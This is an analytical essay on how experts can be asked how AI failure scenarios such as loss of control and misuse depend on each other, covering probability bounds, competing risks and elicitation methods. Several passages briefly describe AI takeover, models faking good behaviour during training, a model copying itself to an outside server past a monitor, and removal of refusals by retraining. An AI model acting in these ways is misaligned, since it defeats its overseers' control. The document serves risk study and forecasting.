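# Eliciting How AI Failure Scenarios Depend on Each Other

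## Why separate probabilities for AI failures are not enough

People who study the risks of advanced AI usually describe several ways it could lead to catastrophe. Humans might lose control of AI systems, someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or a small group might use it to seize a state. Each of these is a failure scenario, a way AI could lead to catastrophe that is described specifically enough for people to tell afterwards whether it happened. Researchers ask experts how probable such scenarios are, and they mostly ask about one at a time.

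Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to loss of control and 10% to catastrophic misuse. The chance that at least one of them happens could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on the chance x that both happen, which nobody has asked the expert about.

| | Misuse happens | Misuse does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control happens | x | 10% − x | 10% |
| Loss of control does not happen | 10% − x | 80% + x | 90% |
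| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The expert's two answers of 10% determine the table's row and column totals but not x, the chance that both catastrophes happen. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum of the three cells where at least one happens, or 20% − x. If the two never happen together, x is zero and the chance of at least one is 20%. If they always happen together, x is 10% and the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, x is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the chance of at least one is 19%.

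More scenarios make the range wider. With five scenarios at 10% each, the chance of at least one can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If all five are independent, it is 41% (one minus 0.9 to the fifth power).

Real surveys leave gaps at least this large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. On average the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Those answers are consistent with any probability from 21.5% to 100% that at least one of the risks causes such harm. Treating the 18 as independent would put that probability at 85% or more, but few readers would take this as the survey's finding.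 Saeri and colleagues wanted a ranking and did not compute a total. They also warn that their categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two figures might count one event twice.

### Joint and conditional probabilities, and their limits

A standalone probability, which statisticians call a marginal probability, concerns one scenario and leaves the others open. A joint probability is the probability that two or more events all happen; x in the table is one. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has or has not happened. The usual notation for "B given A" is P(B | A), and it follows from the other two:

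P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two events are independent if P(B | A) equals P(B), meaning that learning about A does not change the probability of B. Their joint probability is then P(A) × P(B). Otherwise the events are dependent, positively if learning about A raises the probability of B and negatively if it lowers that probability. If learning about A raises the probability of B, learning about B also raises the probability of A, so dependence alone does not show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both.

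With both scenarios at 10%, every other quantity follows from x:

| Chance of both (x) | Chance of at least one | Misuse, if loss of control happens | Misuse, if loss of control does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 1% (independence) | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The last column gives the probability of misuse if loss of control does not happen. It can fall to zero but cannot rise above 11.1%. The range is lopsided because the standalone probabilities are small. The 10% for misuse is an average of the last two columns, weighted 10% and 90%, so even when the second-to-last column is zero, the last column can only reach 10% / 90%, which is the 11.1% limit.

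The limits on x hold for any pair of events. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts from Sandia National Laboratories, give short proofs. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the joint probability cannot exceed P(A). By the same reasoning it cannot exceed P(B). For the lower limit, start from the chance of at least one:

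P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is there because adding the standalone probabilities counts the overlap twice. No probability exceeds 1, so the overlap must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it cannot be negative. Together:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The lower limit on the joint probability rises above zero only when the two standalone probabilities add up to more than 100%. If two events have probabilities of 70% and 80%, for instance, the probability that both happen is at least 50%. For any number of events, the probability that at least one happens is no lower than the largest standalone probability and no higher than the sum of them all, or 100% if the sum is greater. The probability that all of them happen cannot exceed the smallest standalone probability. Maurice Fréchet proved in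 1935 that nobody can tighten these limits without knowing something about how the events depend on each other. An expert who gives a joint probability outside these limits has contradicted their standalone answers.

An expert is often sure only of the direction of a link. Ferson and colleagues give limits for this case too. If loss of control and misuse can only be positively dependent, x lies between 1% and 10%, and the chance of at least one lies between 10% and 19%. Knowing that the dependence is positive lowers the upper limit on that chance by only one percentage point. Negative dependence would narrow the range to between 19% and 20%.

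Assuming independence puts an estimate close to one end of the possible range, and very close when the events are rare. If two failures have probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the chance of at least one lies between 0.2% and 0.3%, and independence gives almost exactly 0.3%. The chance of both could be as high as 0.1%, but independence gives 0.0002%, which is 500 times smaller. So when failures share causes, an analyst who assumes independence slightly overstates the chance of at least one failure and may badly understate the chance of several failures together.

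### Why two experts can differ about dependence

Nobody can look up x, because these probabilities are degrees of belief. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on eliciting dependence, defines two quantities as independent for a person if information about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. On this definition, dependence is "a property of an expert's belief", so experts with different knowledge may disagree about whether the same two quantities are dependent.

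The speed of AI progress can make two failure scenarios dependent. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Suppose an expert gives loss of control and misuse a 10% probability each, applies the same fivefold ratio to both, thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely, and sees no other link between the scenarios. Each scenario then has a probability of 16.7% under rapid progress and 3.3% under slow progress. Multiplying the two probabilities within each case and averaging the results gives a joint probability of 1.4%, compared with 1% if the scenarios were independent. Loss of control would be evidence that progress had been rapid, so on learning of it the expert should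 raise the probability of misuse from 10% to 14.4%.

A colleague who accepts all of this but is already certain that progress will be rapid gives misuse a probability of 16.7%, whether or not loss of control happens. For this colleague, the scenarios are independent. Neither expert has made a mistake in probability. One may know more about the speed of progress, and evidence on that point could lead them to agree.

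Even with a shared condition that multiplies both risks by five, the chance of at least one catastrophe in this example falls only from 19% to 18.6%, and the misuse risk is still 9.5% if loss of control does not happen. An expert who says that solving one problem would halve the risk of another needs to point to a much stronger shared cause, or to a direct path from one failure to the other.

### Decisions that turn on dependence

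Total risk is the clearest example. A government that would halt a project at a 15% chance of catastrophe cannot tell from 10% estimates for each of two failures whether the project reaches that threshold.

Deciding which problem to work on first is harder. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies how to divide a budget among several independent risks, any one of which would end humanity. The best division maximises the product of the survival probabilities, so the value of reducing one risk depends on how large the others are. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, since 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. The effect is small in the opening example, where misuse is at 10% and taking one point off loss of control adds 0.9 points to overall survival.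 People divide the budget poorly even when the risks are independent. In the study, participants dividing an imaginary $100 million among three risks spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

That analysis assumes independence, and the answer can change completely without it. Suppose loss of control and misuse always occur together, so that x is 10%. If loss of control causes the misuse, preventing it removes the whole 10%. If thieves who steal a powerful model would cause both, preventing loss of control alone leaves misuse at 10%, which doesn't help someone who cares only whether a catastrophe happens. The joint probability is the same in both cases. Choosing between the two problems therefore requires knowing both the dependence and its cause, so an analyst has to define "solved" before asking anyone about it.

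The third decision is whether one safeguard covers several failures. In the theft example, better security around the model would reduce both risks, and an agency that judged its value by the misuse estimate alone would spend too little on it. Shared causes can also defeat several safeguards at once. Developers often rely on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, each of which should be enough if the others fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques that each fail with probability 10% will all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if they are independent, and of 10% if they fail in exactly the same conditions. If there is even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times the independent estimate.

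Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. Three of the cheapest to apply are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three might fail under almost all the same conditions, including when a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or when it behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. The comparison rests on argument and on their reading of the literature, and they call it exploratory. It gives a reason to doubt the one-in-ten-billion figure but no basis for replacing it with another number.

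### When standalone probabilities are enough

Many tasks don't require information about dependence, including ranking scenarios by probability and making any decision that concerns a single scenario.

Separate probabilities are also enough to calculate expected losses, provided the losses add up. If loss of control and misuse each have a 10% chance of happening and would each cost $100 billion, the expected cost is $20 billion whatever x, the chance of both, may be. An insurer would still want to know x, since it could face up to a 10% chance of paying $200 billion at once. Losses from extinction don't add up this way because, as Elga and colleagues point out, once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others happen too.

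Separate probabilities are sometimes enough. If the analyst has defined the scenarios so that no two can both happen, every joint probability is zero, and the total probability that at least one happens is the sum of the separate probabilities. Even when scenarios can overlap, the limits on the total may be narrow. Scenarios at 30% and 1% give a total between 30% and 31%, and few decisions would depend on the difference. It takes little effort to calculate the limits first and check whether the decision changes anywhere between them.

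### Why the missing numbers must come from experts

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. An analyst writes the questions, prepares the experts, records their answers and usually combines them. It is slow and expensive, and nobody should prefer it where good records exist, but there are none for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI risk modelling with flood insurance, where modellers can check their predictions against past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose.

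Dependence is even harder to estimate from records. Estimating x by counting would require many histories, some with both failures, some with one and some with neither. There is only one history, and by 2050 it will fall into only one cell of the two-by-two table. Data can still help with parts of the question, such as what current models can do or how past incidents unfolded, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without such material.

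An analyst who doesn't elicit dependence still makes an assumption about it. Adding the two standalone probabilities sets x to zero, and multiplying them sets it to 1%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and they think this assumption is rarely justified. Modelers may make it partly because, as Werner and colleagues found, there is extensive guidance on eliciting single uncertain quantities but very little on eliciting how several of them depend on one another.

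## Defining the scenarios and what it means for one to be solved

Before asking experts how loss of control and misuse depend on each other, an analyst has to define each scenario and what would count as preventing it. Experts who use different definitions will give different estimates even when they agree about AI.

### Writing scenarios that people can judge

A usable scenario describes an event. Many published risk categories describe a condition instead. "Dangerous capabilities", the category with the highest figure in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, could precede almost any AI catastrophe, and nobody could name the day on which it happened. The examples below use two definitions:

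- Loss of control (A): by 31 December 2050, more than 10% of the world's population has died within a single five-year period because AI systems pursued aims that neither their developers nor their users intended.
- Misuse (B): by 31 December 2050, more than 10% of the world's population has died within a single five-year period because people deliberately used AI systems to kill or to seize power.

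After a catastrophe, people could count the deaths but might argue for years about the cause. So the analyst can ask experts to predict what an imaginary panel with full access to the developers' records would conclude. The worst catastrophes might leave nobody to sit on such a panel, but imagining one still gives every expert the same standard.

The choice of deadline can greatly change a scenario's probability. A hazard of 2% a year gives an 18% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a 63% chance within fifty. Deadlines are harder to apply to slow catastrophes, which have no obvious date. For example, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a philosophical paper on how the two risks trade off, describes a gradual takeover in which competition pushes people to hand more and more control to AI until society no longer responds to humans. To include that scenario,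 an analyst would have to choose a visible sign of it and apply the deadline to that sign.

Both scenarios defined above can occur in the same history. The scenarios in a 2021 survey of AI researchers also overlapped. An analyst can instead define scenarios that exclude each other, but that fixes their joint probability at zero before experts give any estimates. Experts need to know whether the scenarios they are assessing can occur together.

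Chains of events are the hardest to classify. Suppose a group steals a powerful model, strips out its safeguards to seize a state, and then loses control of it. The catastrophe is misuse if classified by how it started, but loss of control if classified by what directly caused the deaths. If an expert puts loss of control at 10%, and four of those ten percentage points come from chains that begin with misuse, the expert will report 6% for loss of control when only the start of a chain counts and 10% when the end counts. For eliciting dependence, it is best to count such a chain under both scenarios, because the analyst wants to measure their overlap. A simple test for whether a chain belongs under a scenario is whether the deaths would have happened without the cause named in that scenario's definition.

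Experts also make assumptions about the rest of the world. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different futures without saying so, such as ones where AI companies spend a lot or a little on safety. The analyst should therefore tell experts whether to assume present safeguards or the ones they expect.

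### Five kinds of link

The simplest link is a common cause, such as hurried development. Reactor engineers call the equivalent problem a common-cause failure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that races between companies or states encourage recklessness and so raise every kind of AI risk. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back. A hurried developer has less time for all of this.

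One failure can also trigger another, as in the chain that began with a stolen model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that thieves who obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are effectively in the position of its designers and can retrain it for their own ends. This kind of link has a direction, since preventing misuse would also prevent the losses of control that start with it, while preventing loss of control would not prevent the original misuse.

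Some catastrophes prevent others. If an AI system takes power from all of humanity in 2035, no group of people can use AI to seize a state in 2040. The two scenarios are therefore negatively dependent, even if their causes are unrelated.

A shared safeguard also links failures. A company might use one system for monitoring its models' activity to catch both a customer designing a pathogen and a model copying itself to an outside server. If the monitor breaks, the company misses both. Hurry makes dangerous attempts more common, whereas a broken monitor does harm only if a person or a model makes an attempt.

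The last link between scenarios is that solving one problem may encourage companies to release AI sooner or more widely, which exposes the world to whatever problems remain.

### When solving one problem raises another risk

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives the best-known version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy an AI even if the problem is unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore leads to earlier deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making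 an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the concentration of power that highly coordinated AI economies might produce.

Made-up numbers help test the argument. Suppose A is legible, B is illegible, and they never both happen. Deploying with A unsolved carries a 10% risk of A. The risk of B is 15% if leaders deploy early and 10% if they wait until somebody solves A.

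| | Risk of A | Risk of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve A now, and deployment comes early | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| A stays unsolved, and leaders wait | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| A stays unsolved, and leaders deploy anyway | 10% | 15% | 25% |

If leaders would certainly wait, solving A raises the total from 10% to 15%, as Dai fears. If they are as likely to deploy as to wait, leaving A unsolved gives an average of 17.5%, so solving it is better. The two choices are equal when the chance that leaders wait is two thirds.

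Several people replying to Dai dispute the assumption that leaders wait. One notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competitive pressure to force deployment even if leaders were shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Later events give Dai some support. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic did this by choice, and a delay at one company gains little time if its rivals carry on.

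Dai responds by restricting the argument to problems that delay deployment, such as a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons on request. The argument then holds, but it applies to fewer problems. A commenter gives Anthropic's model spec, which describes how its models should behave, as an example of a problem it leaves out. The company would be very unlikely to delay a release because the spec was mediocre, so improving the spec lowers risk without making the release come sooner.

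Other replies concern effects that the table leaves out. Dai reports a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, may build the knowledge needed for a less legible one, such as aligning far more capable models. In that case, solving A also lowers B. A commenter who shares Dai's conclusion worries that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gives training on human ratings as the main example. That would raise B even if deployment dates stayed the same.

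So the link is possible, but the argument doesn't support a general rule against solving visible problems. An analyst can ask experts separately how likely leaders are to wait and how much the extra time would reduce the other risk. Dai's point also matters for the list of scenarios, because experts asked only about familiar dangers will leave out the illegible ones. Adding a scenario for "any other AI catastrophe" lets them include that risk.

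Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a way that alignment techniques could raise misuse risk regardless of release dates. To carry out a long plan with an AI, a user needs it to do what they want. Many alignment techniques make models more obedient, and so more useful to a would-be dictator as well. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this, and anyone able to retrain a model can remove the refusals. But an AI aligned with everybody's interests would have reason to resist misuse, and a very capable one might succeed. Work on making models' behaviour stable against hostile inputs could also reduce misuse without making them more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some influential alignment techniques probably do raise misuse risk, though they call the matter speculative. An expert asked how solving alignment would affect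 misuse therefore also needs to know which technique solved it.

### Learning that A did not happen, and preventing it

"Suppose A does not happen" can mean two things. Under an observed condition, the expert learns that A did not happen, which is also evidence about the world. Under an imposed condition, somebody takes an action that prevents A, and everything else stays the same except for what that action changes.

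The LessWrong post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* illustrates the difference with Covid. Countries with more deaths were more likely to impose lockdowns, so learning that a country locked down could be a reason to expect more deaths there, even if lockdowns saved lives. The forecasting company FutureSearch builds this distinction into its software. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to one tool for conditions that describe how the world turns out and another for conditions they control, such as how much to fund a project.

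The earlier example of fast and slow AI progress shows the same difference between learning that a failure did not happen and preventing it. If we learn that loss of control did not happen, that is a sign that progress was slow, so our estimate of the misuse risk falls from 10% to 9.5%. If a technical fix prevents loss of control without changing the speed of progress, the misuse risk stays at 10%.

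Each kind of link has its own pattern, if it is the only one at work:

| Link | Risk of B on learning that A did not happen | Risk of B if somebody prevents A |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried development raises both | Falls | Stays the same |
| A triggers B | Falls | Falls |
| B triggers A | Falls | Stays the same |
| A leaves no room for B | Rises | Rises |
| The same safeguard guards against both | Falls | Stays the same, unless the action strengthens that safeguard |
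| Solving A speeds up deployment | Depends on why A did not happen | Rises |

Several links usually operate together, and they can cancel out. An expert whose estimate for B doesn't change on learning that A did not happen may still believe in two strong links with opposite effects, so it helps to ask for reasons as well as numbers.

### Two hazards over fifty years

The two conditions can lead to different answers even when A and B share no causes. Suppose either catastrophe would wipe out humanity, so whichever happens first prevents the other. Suppose also that A occurs at a constant rate of 1% a year and B at a constant rate of 2%, independently of each other.

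The combined rate is 3% a year, so the chance that neither happens in 50 years is e^(−0.03 × 50), or 22.3%. Out of 1,000 such histories, 777 end in catastrophe. B is twice as likely as A to happen at any moment, so 518 end in B and 259 in A.

| Condition | Calculation | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 518 / 1,000 | 52% |
| On learning that A did not happen | 518 / (1,000 − 259) | 70% |
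| If somebody makes A impossible | 1 − e^(−0.02 × 50) | 63% |

Learning that A did not happen rules out the 259 histories that A ended. B ended a large share of the remaining 741, because in many of them A didn't happen only because B came first. Making A impossible instead keeps all 1,000 histories. The 259 that A would have ended continue, and B happens in 114 of them before the fifty years are over.

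Work that makes A impossible therefore cuts the total risk by 14.5 percentage points, from 78% to 63%, even though A ends 26% of histories without that work. An analyst who mistakenly used the 70% figure would estimate a cut of only 8 points. If A and B could both happen in the same history, the risk from B would be 63% in all three rows.

### Why records of first failures cannot reveal dependence

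Statisticians call A and B competing risks, because once one happens, nobody can observe when the other would have happened. In medicine, similarly, someone who dies of heart disease might also have been at unusual risk of cancer, since the diseases can share risk factors. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* explains that no test on such data can rule this out.

The proof goes back to Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. Tsiatis calls the chance of surviving or dying from a cause "crude" when other causes are also present, and "net" when that cause is the only possible one. In the two-hazard example, 52% is a crude risk and 63% is a net risk. Records of when people died and from what cause contain only crude risks.

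Tsiatis proved that a model with independent causes can reproduce any such records exactly, even if the real causes were closely linked. The model gives each cause its own independent hazard. At each age, that hazard is the rate at which people die of the cause divided by the share of people still alive. The independent model's good fit is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

Suppose an analyst could inspect all 1,000 histories and found that A came first in 259, B in 518 and neither in 223, with the timing that constant rates would produce. At least three explanations would fit:

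- A and B have separate causes. Preventing A leaves a 63% risk from B.
- Thieves steal a powerful model at a rate of 3% a year. A third of the time they lose control of it, and otherwise they misuse it. If loss of control were impossible, they would misuse it every time, so preventing A leaves a 78% risk from B.
- Wherever A struck, AI systems were too disobedient for anybody to misuse them within the fifty years. Preventing A leaves a 52% risk from B.

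The records do show that, if A were prevented, the risk from B would be between 52% and 78%. It cannot be lower than 52% because preventing A would not change the histories in which B came first. It cannot be higher than 78% because the histories that escaped both catastrophes would still escape B. These limits hold only if preventing A doesn't change B, for example by speeding up deployment. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss limits of this kind for a machine with two ways of failing, and credit them to Peterson.

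Wrongly assuming independence can produce a large error even with perfect data. In an example from Tsiatis with two causes of death, 37% of individuals would live to age 10, in arbitrary units, if the first cause were the only one. Those who would survive longest against one cause tend to die early from the other. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 14% instead.

Data on explanatory variables, such as age or smoking, can sometimes make it possible to recover the dependence. Heckman and Honoré give conditions for this in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). But the method requires many cases with different characteristics, and there is only one human history to study.

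### Partial solutions and who pays for them

"A is solved" might mean that a method exists, that the leading companies use it, or that everybody able to build dangerous AI uses it. These meanings differ greatly because developers may not use a method that puts them at a disadvantage. Dung and Mai call this disadvantage the safety tax, and it usually consists mainly of lost performance. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be safe but ignored by many developers.

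Two of the techniques Dung and Mai compare avoid most of the failure conditions that the cheaper ones share, but cost far more. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid these costs for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to bear them. An expert could therefore believe that Scientist AI would work and still think loss of control likely, because companies might not use it.

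Incomplete adoption leaves some of the risk in place. If a method works perfectly but developers responsible for three tenths of a 10% risk refuse to use it, 3% remains. The source of the resources can also change the other risk. A company that staffs control research by moving people away from misuse prevention may raise the risk of misuse. If only careful companies fund the work, less careful ones may overtake them, and both risks could rise.

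A solution can also work only partially. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could leave most of the takeover risk while making an AI obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match those of certain people now, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as theirs do. Static alignment leaves more risk of losing control later, while dynamic alignment allows more misuse because the people in charge can steer the AI through a long and changing plan. An expert told only that "alignment is solved" could reasonably assume either kind.

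### A wording for "given that A is solved"

The phrase "given that" is ambiguous between the two conditions, so it is safer to spell out how the expert comes to suppose that A does not happen. For the observed condition, this is enough:

> Suppose you learn in January 2051 that loss of control, as defined above, did not happen by the end of 2050. You learn nothing else. What is the probability that misuse, as defined above, happened by then?

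The wording of the imposed condition has to specify who uses the solution and who pays for it, and keep the expert from taking the solution as evidence that everything else is going well too. It also holds the models' obedience fixed. An analyst who wants to include the effect of greater obedience on misuse should change the sentence that fixes it.

> Suppose that tomorrow researchers publish a method that completely prevents loss of control, as defined above. Everybody who builds or runs AI systems uses it from then on, and new public money covers the cost. Using it does not change how capable the systems are, how well they follow instructions or how often they refuse harmful requests. The researchers found the method by luck, so the discovery is no evidence of how careful developers are, how fast AI is advancing or how hard other safety problems are. Developers, governments and criminals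 respond as you think they really would, which may include releasing AI systems sooner or more widely. What is the probability that misuse, as defined above, happens by 31 December 2050?

A follow-up question isolates the effect of deployment, which is the first answer minus the second:

> Now suppose the same method appears, but AI systems come out on the same dates and reach the same users as they would have without it. What is the probability of misuse by 31 December 2050?

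## Choosing how to ask about dependence

The last section ended with questions about conditional probabilities, but an analyst can ask about the same belief in other ways. Suppose an expert thinks loss of control and misuse each have a 10% chance of happening, and that there is a 5% chance of both. The table lists seven questions an analyst could ask this expert and the answers that follow from those beliefs. All seven questions use the earlier definitions, with the end of 2050 as the deadline.

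| Form | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Suppose you learn that loss of control happened. What is the probability that misuse happened too? | 50% |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that loss of control and misuse both happen? | 5% |
| Two-by-two table | Imagine 1,000 possible futures. In how many do both happen, only loss of control, only misuse, and neither? | 50, 50, 50, 850 |
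| Ratio | How many times likelier is misuse if loss of control happens than if it does not? | 9 |
| Correlation | On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the correlation between loss of control and misuse? | 0.44 |
| Concordance | Take two possible futures that differ both in whether loss of control happens and in whether misuse happens. What is the probability that both catastrophes fall in the same one? | 94% |
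| Verbal scale | From 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive), how strong is the relationship between loss of control and misuse? | About 5 |

### What each question assumes

A conditional probability suits one-off events because the expert only has to imagine a single history and judge what else happened in it. It also works for measurable quantities. According to Werner and colleagues, a common method is to tell the expert that one quantity turned out above its median, the value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and ask for the probability that the other did too. An answer of 50% means the two are independent. A catastrophe has no median, so an answer means independence only if it matches the expert's own standalone probability, which is 10% here. Experts who forget that figure can report a link they do not believe in.

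A joint probability is a single number, but experts who think two scenarios are independent have to multiply the scenarios' probabilities to express that, and Werner and colleagues report that people find even this unintuitive. Joint probabilities are also small when the events are rare, so a few percentage points can separate independence from strong dependence. In the example, 1% means the scenarios are independent, and 5% means misuse is five times as likely given loss of control as it is overall.

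The two-by-two table collects the same information, but the expert can see all four outcomes and their totals at once. The expert makes only three judgements, since the fourth number is whatever remains of the 1,000 futures. The futures are a way of writing down a degree of belief, so the events don't have to be repeatable.

Ratios are how people often talk about risk, and an expert who cannot choose between 1% and 10% for misuse may still be confident that loss of control would double it. But the question has to specify what the comparison is with. The expert in the example thinks misuse is nine times likelier if loss of control happens than if it does not, and five times likelier than its standalone probability. If r is the ratio between the two conditional probabilities, then

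P(B | not A) = P(B) / (1 + (r − 1) × P(A))

An analyst who interpreted "five times" as r would calculate a joint probability of 3.6% instead of 5%. Ratios also have upper limits. If misuse has a standalone probability of 30%, it can't become five times as likely, because that would be 150%.

Correlation causes more trouble. For two yes-or-no events, it is

(P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

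A correlation of zero means the two scenarios are independent, but the lowest and highest possible correlations depend on their standalone probabilities. If both scenarios have a 10% probability, the correlation cannot fall below −0.11. If one is at 1% and the other at 10%, it cannot rise above 0.30, even if the rarer one never happens without the other. An expert who thought the link in this second case was moderately strong might answer 0.5, which is impossible. For measurable quantities such as height or river flow, analysts can avoid this problem by using rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size and can run from −1 to 1 whatever the separate distributions look like.

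The concordance method needs a population to draw pairs from. Clemen and Reilly, in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the example of two men picked at random: if the first weighs less than the second, what is the probability that he is also shorter? Two men are easy to picture, but an expert asked how temperature relates to the size of an endangered frog population would have to imagine a second, independent population of the same frogs. Clemen and Reilly suggest that the method may be less useful for one-time events such as the extinction of a species. It works even less well for rare yes-or-no events, because most pairs of futures are uninformative. If loss of control and misuse are independent and each has a 10% probability, only about 3% of pairs differ on both.

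A related method is to ask for the probability that two quantities fall on the same side of their medians. Werner and colleagues think it should be used more. For catastrophes, the equivalent is the probability that both happen or neither does, which is 90% in the example and would be 82% under independence. Nearly all of either figure comes from futures in which neither happens, so the answer gives little information about how the two catastrophes depend on each other.

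Verbal scales are quick to use, but someone has to convert the words into numbers. Nuclear engineers have their own verbal scale for linked human errors. The scale in the table comes from an experiment in which researchers subtracted 4 from each answer and divided by 3 to get a correlation, so a 5 becomes 0.33 and a 6 becomes 0.67. If loss of control and misuse each have a 10% probability, moving from 5 to 6 raises the probability of misuse given loss of control from 40% to 70%. A 7, labelled "very strong", becomes a perfect correlation, which few people who choose it can mean.

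### What the experiments found

The best-known comparison favours asking people directly for a correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested six methods in two experiments. Direct correlation estimates were more accurate than estimates from the other five methods, varied less between people and did not lead to mathematically inconsistent answers. Participants also found this method the least difficult. Experience with the quantities and training in the method both helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers to several forms of question could improve accuracy.

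Werner and colleagues report that the participants were MBA students with basic statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, two stocks, or a stock and a market index. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate, and converting them to correlations often gave values outside the possible range. The verbal scale did well on both accuracy and consistency, and concordance was reasonably accurate and rarely inconsistent.

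An earlier pilot suggests that direct correlation has a smaller lead over at least some other methods. In 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns, whose true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. Each student gave a direct correlation, a concordance probability and a conditional percentile. To give a conditional percentile, a student might learn that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and estimate the percentile of his weight. An answer of 60 implies a correlation of 0.5, because 60 is half as far from 50 as 70 is. The average error was 0.24 for direct correlations and percentiles, and 0.25 for concordance. The students found direct correlation somewhat easier, but all of them had met the concept before.

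Whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. Clemen and Reilly tested this with an imaginary airline deciding whether to buy a plane. They moved each of four correlations up or down by 0.25 in every valid combination, and half of the resulting estimates of average profit fell within 7% of the original. The same error matters more for AI scenarios. If loss of control and misuse are independent and each has a 10% probability, an expert who gives a correlation of 0.25 instead of zero raises the implied probability of misuse from 10% to 32.5% given loss of control, and lowers it from 10% to 7.5% without loss of control.

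Werner and colleagues describe three other experiments that complicate the ranking. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) also found that people gave inconsistent conditional probabilities, but performance improved greatly when participants were given a joint probability table to work with. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from having to keep the rest of the table in mind, which an analyst can fix by showing people the table.

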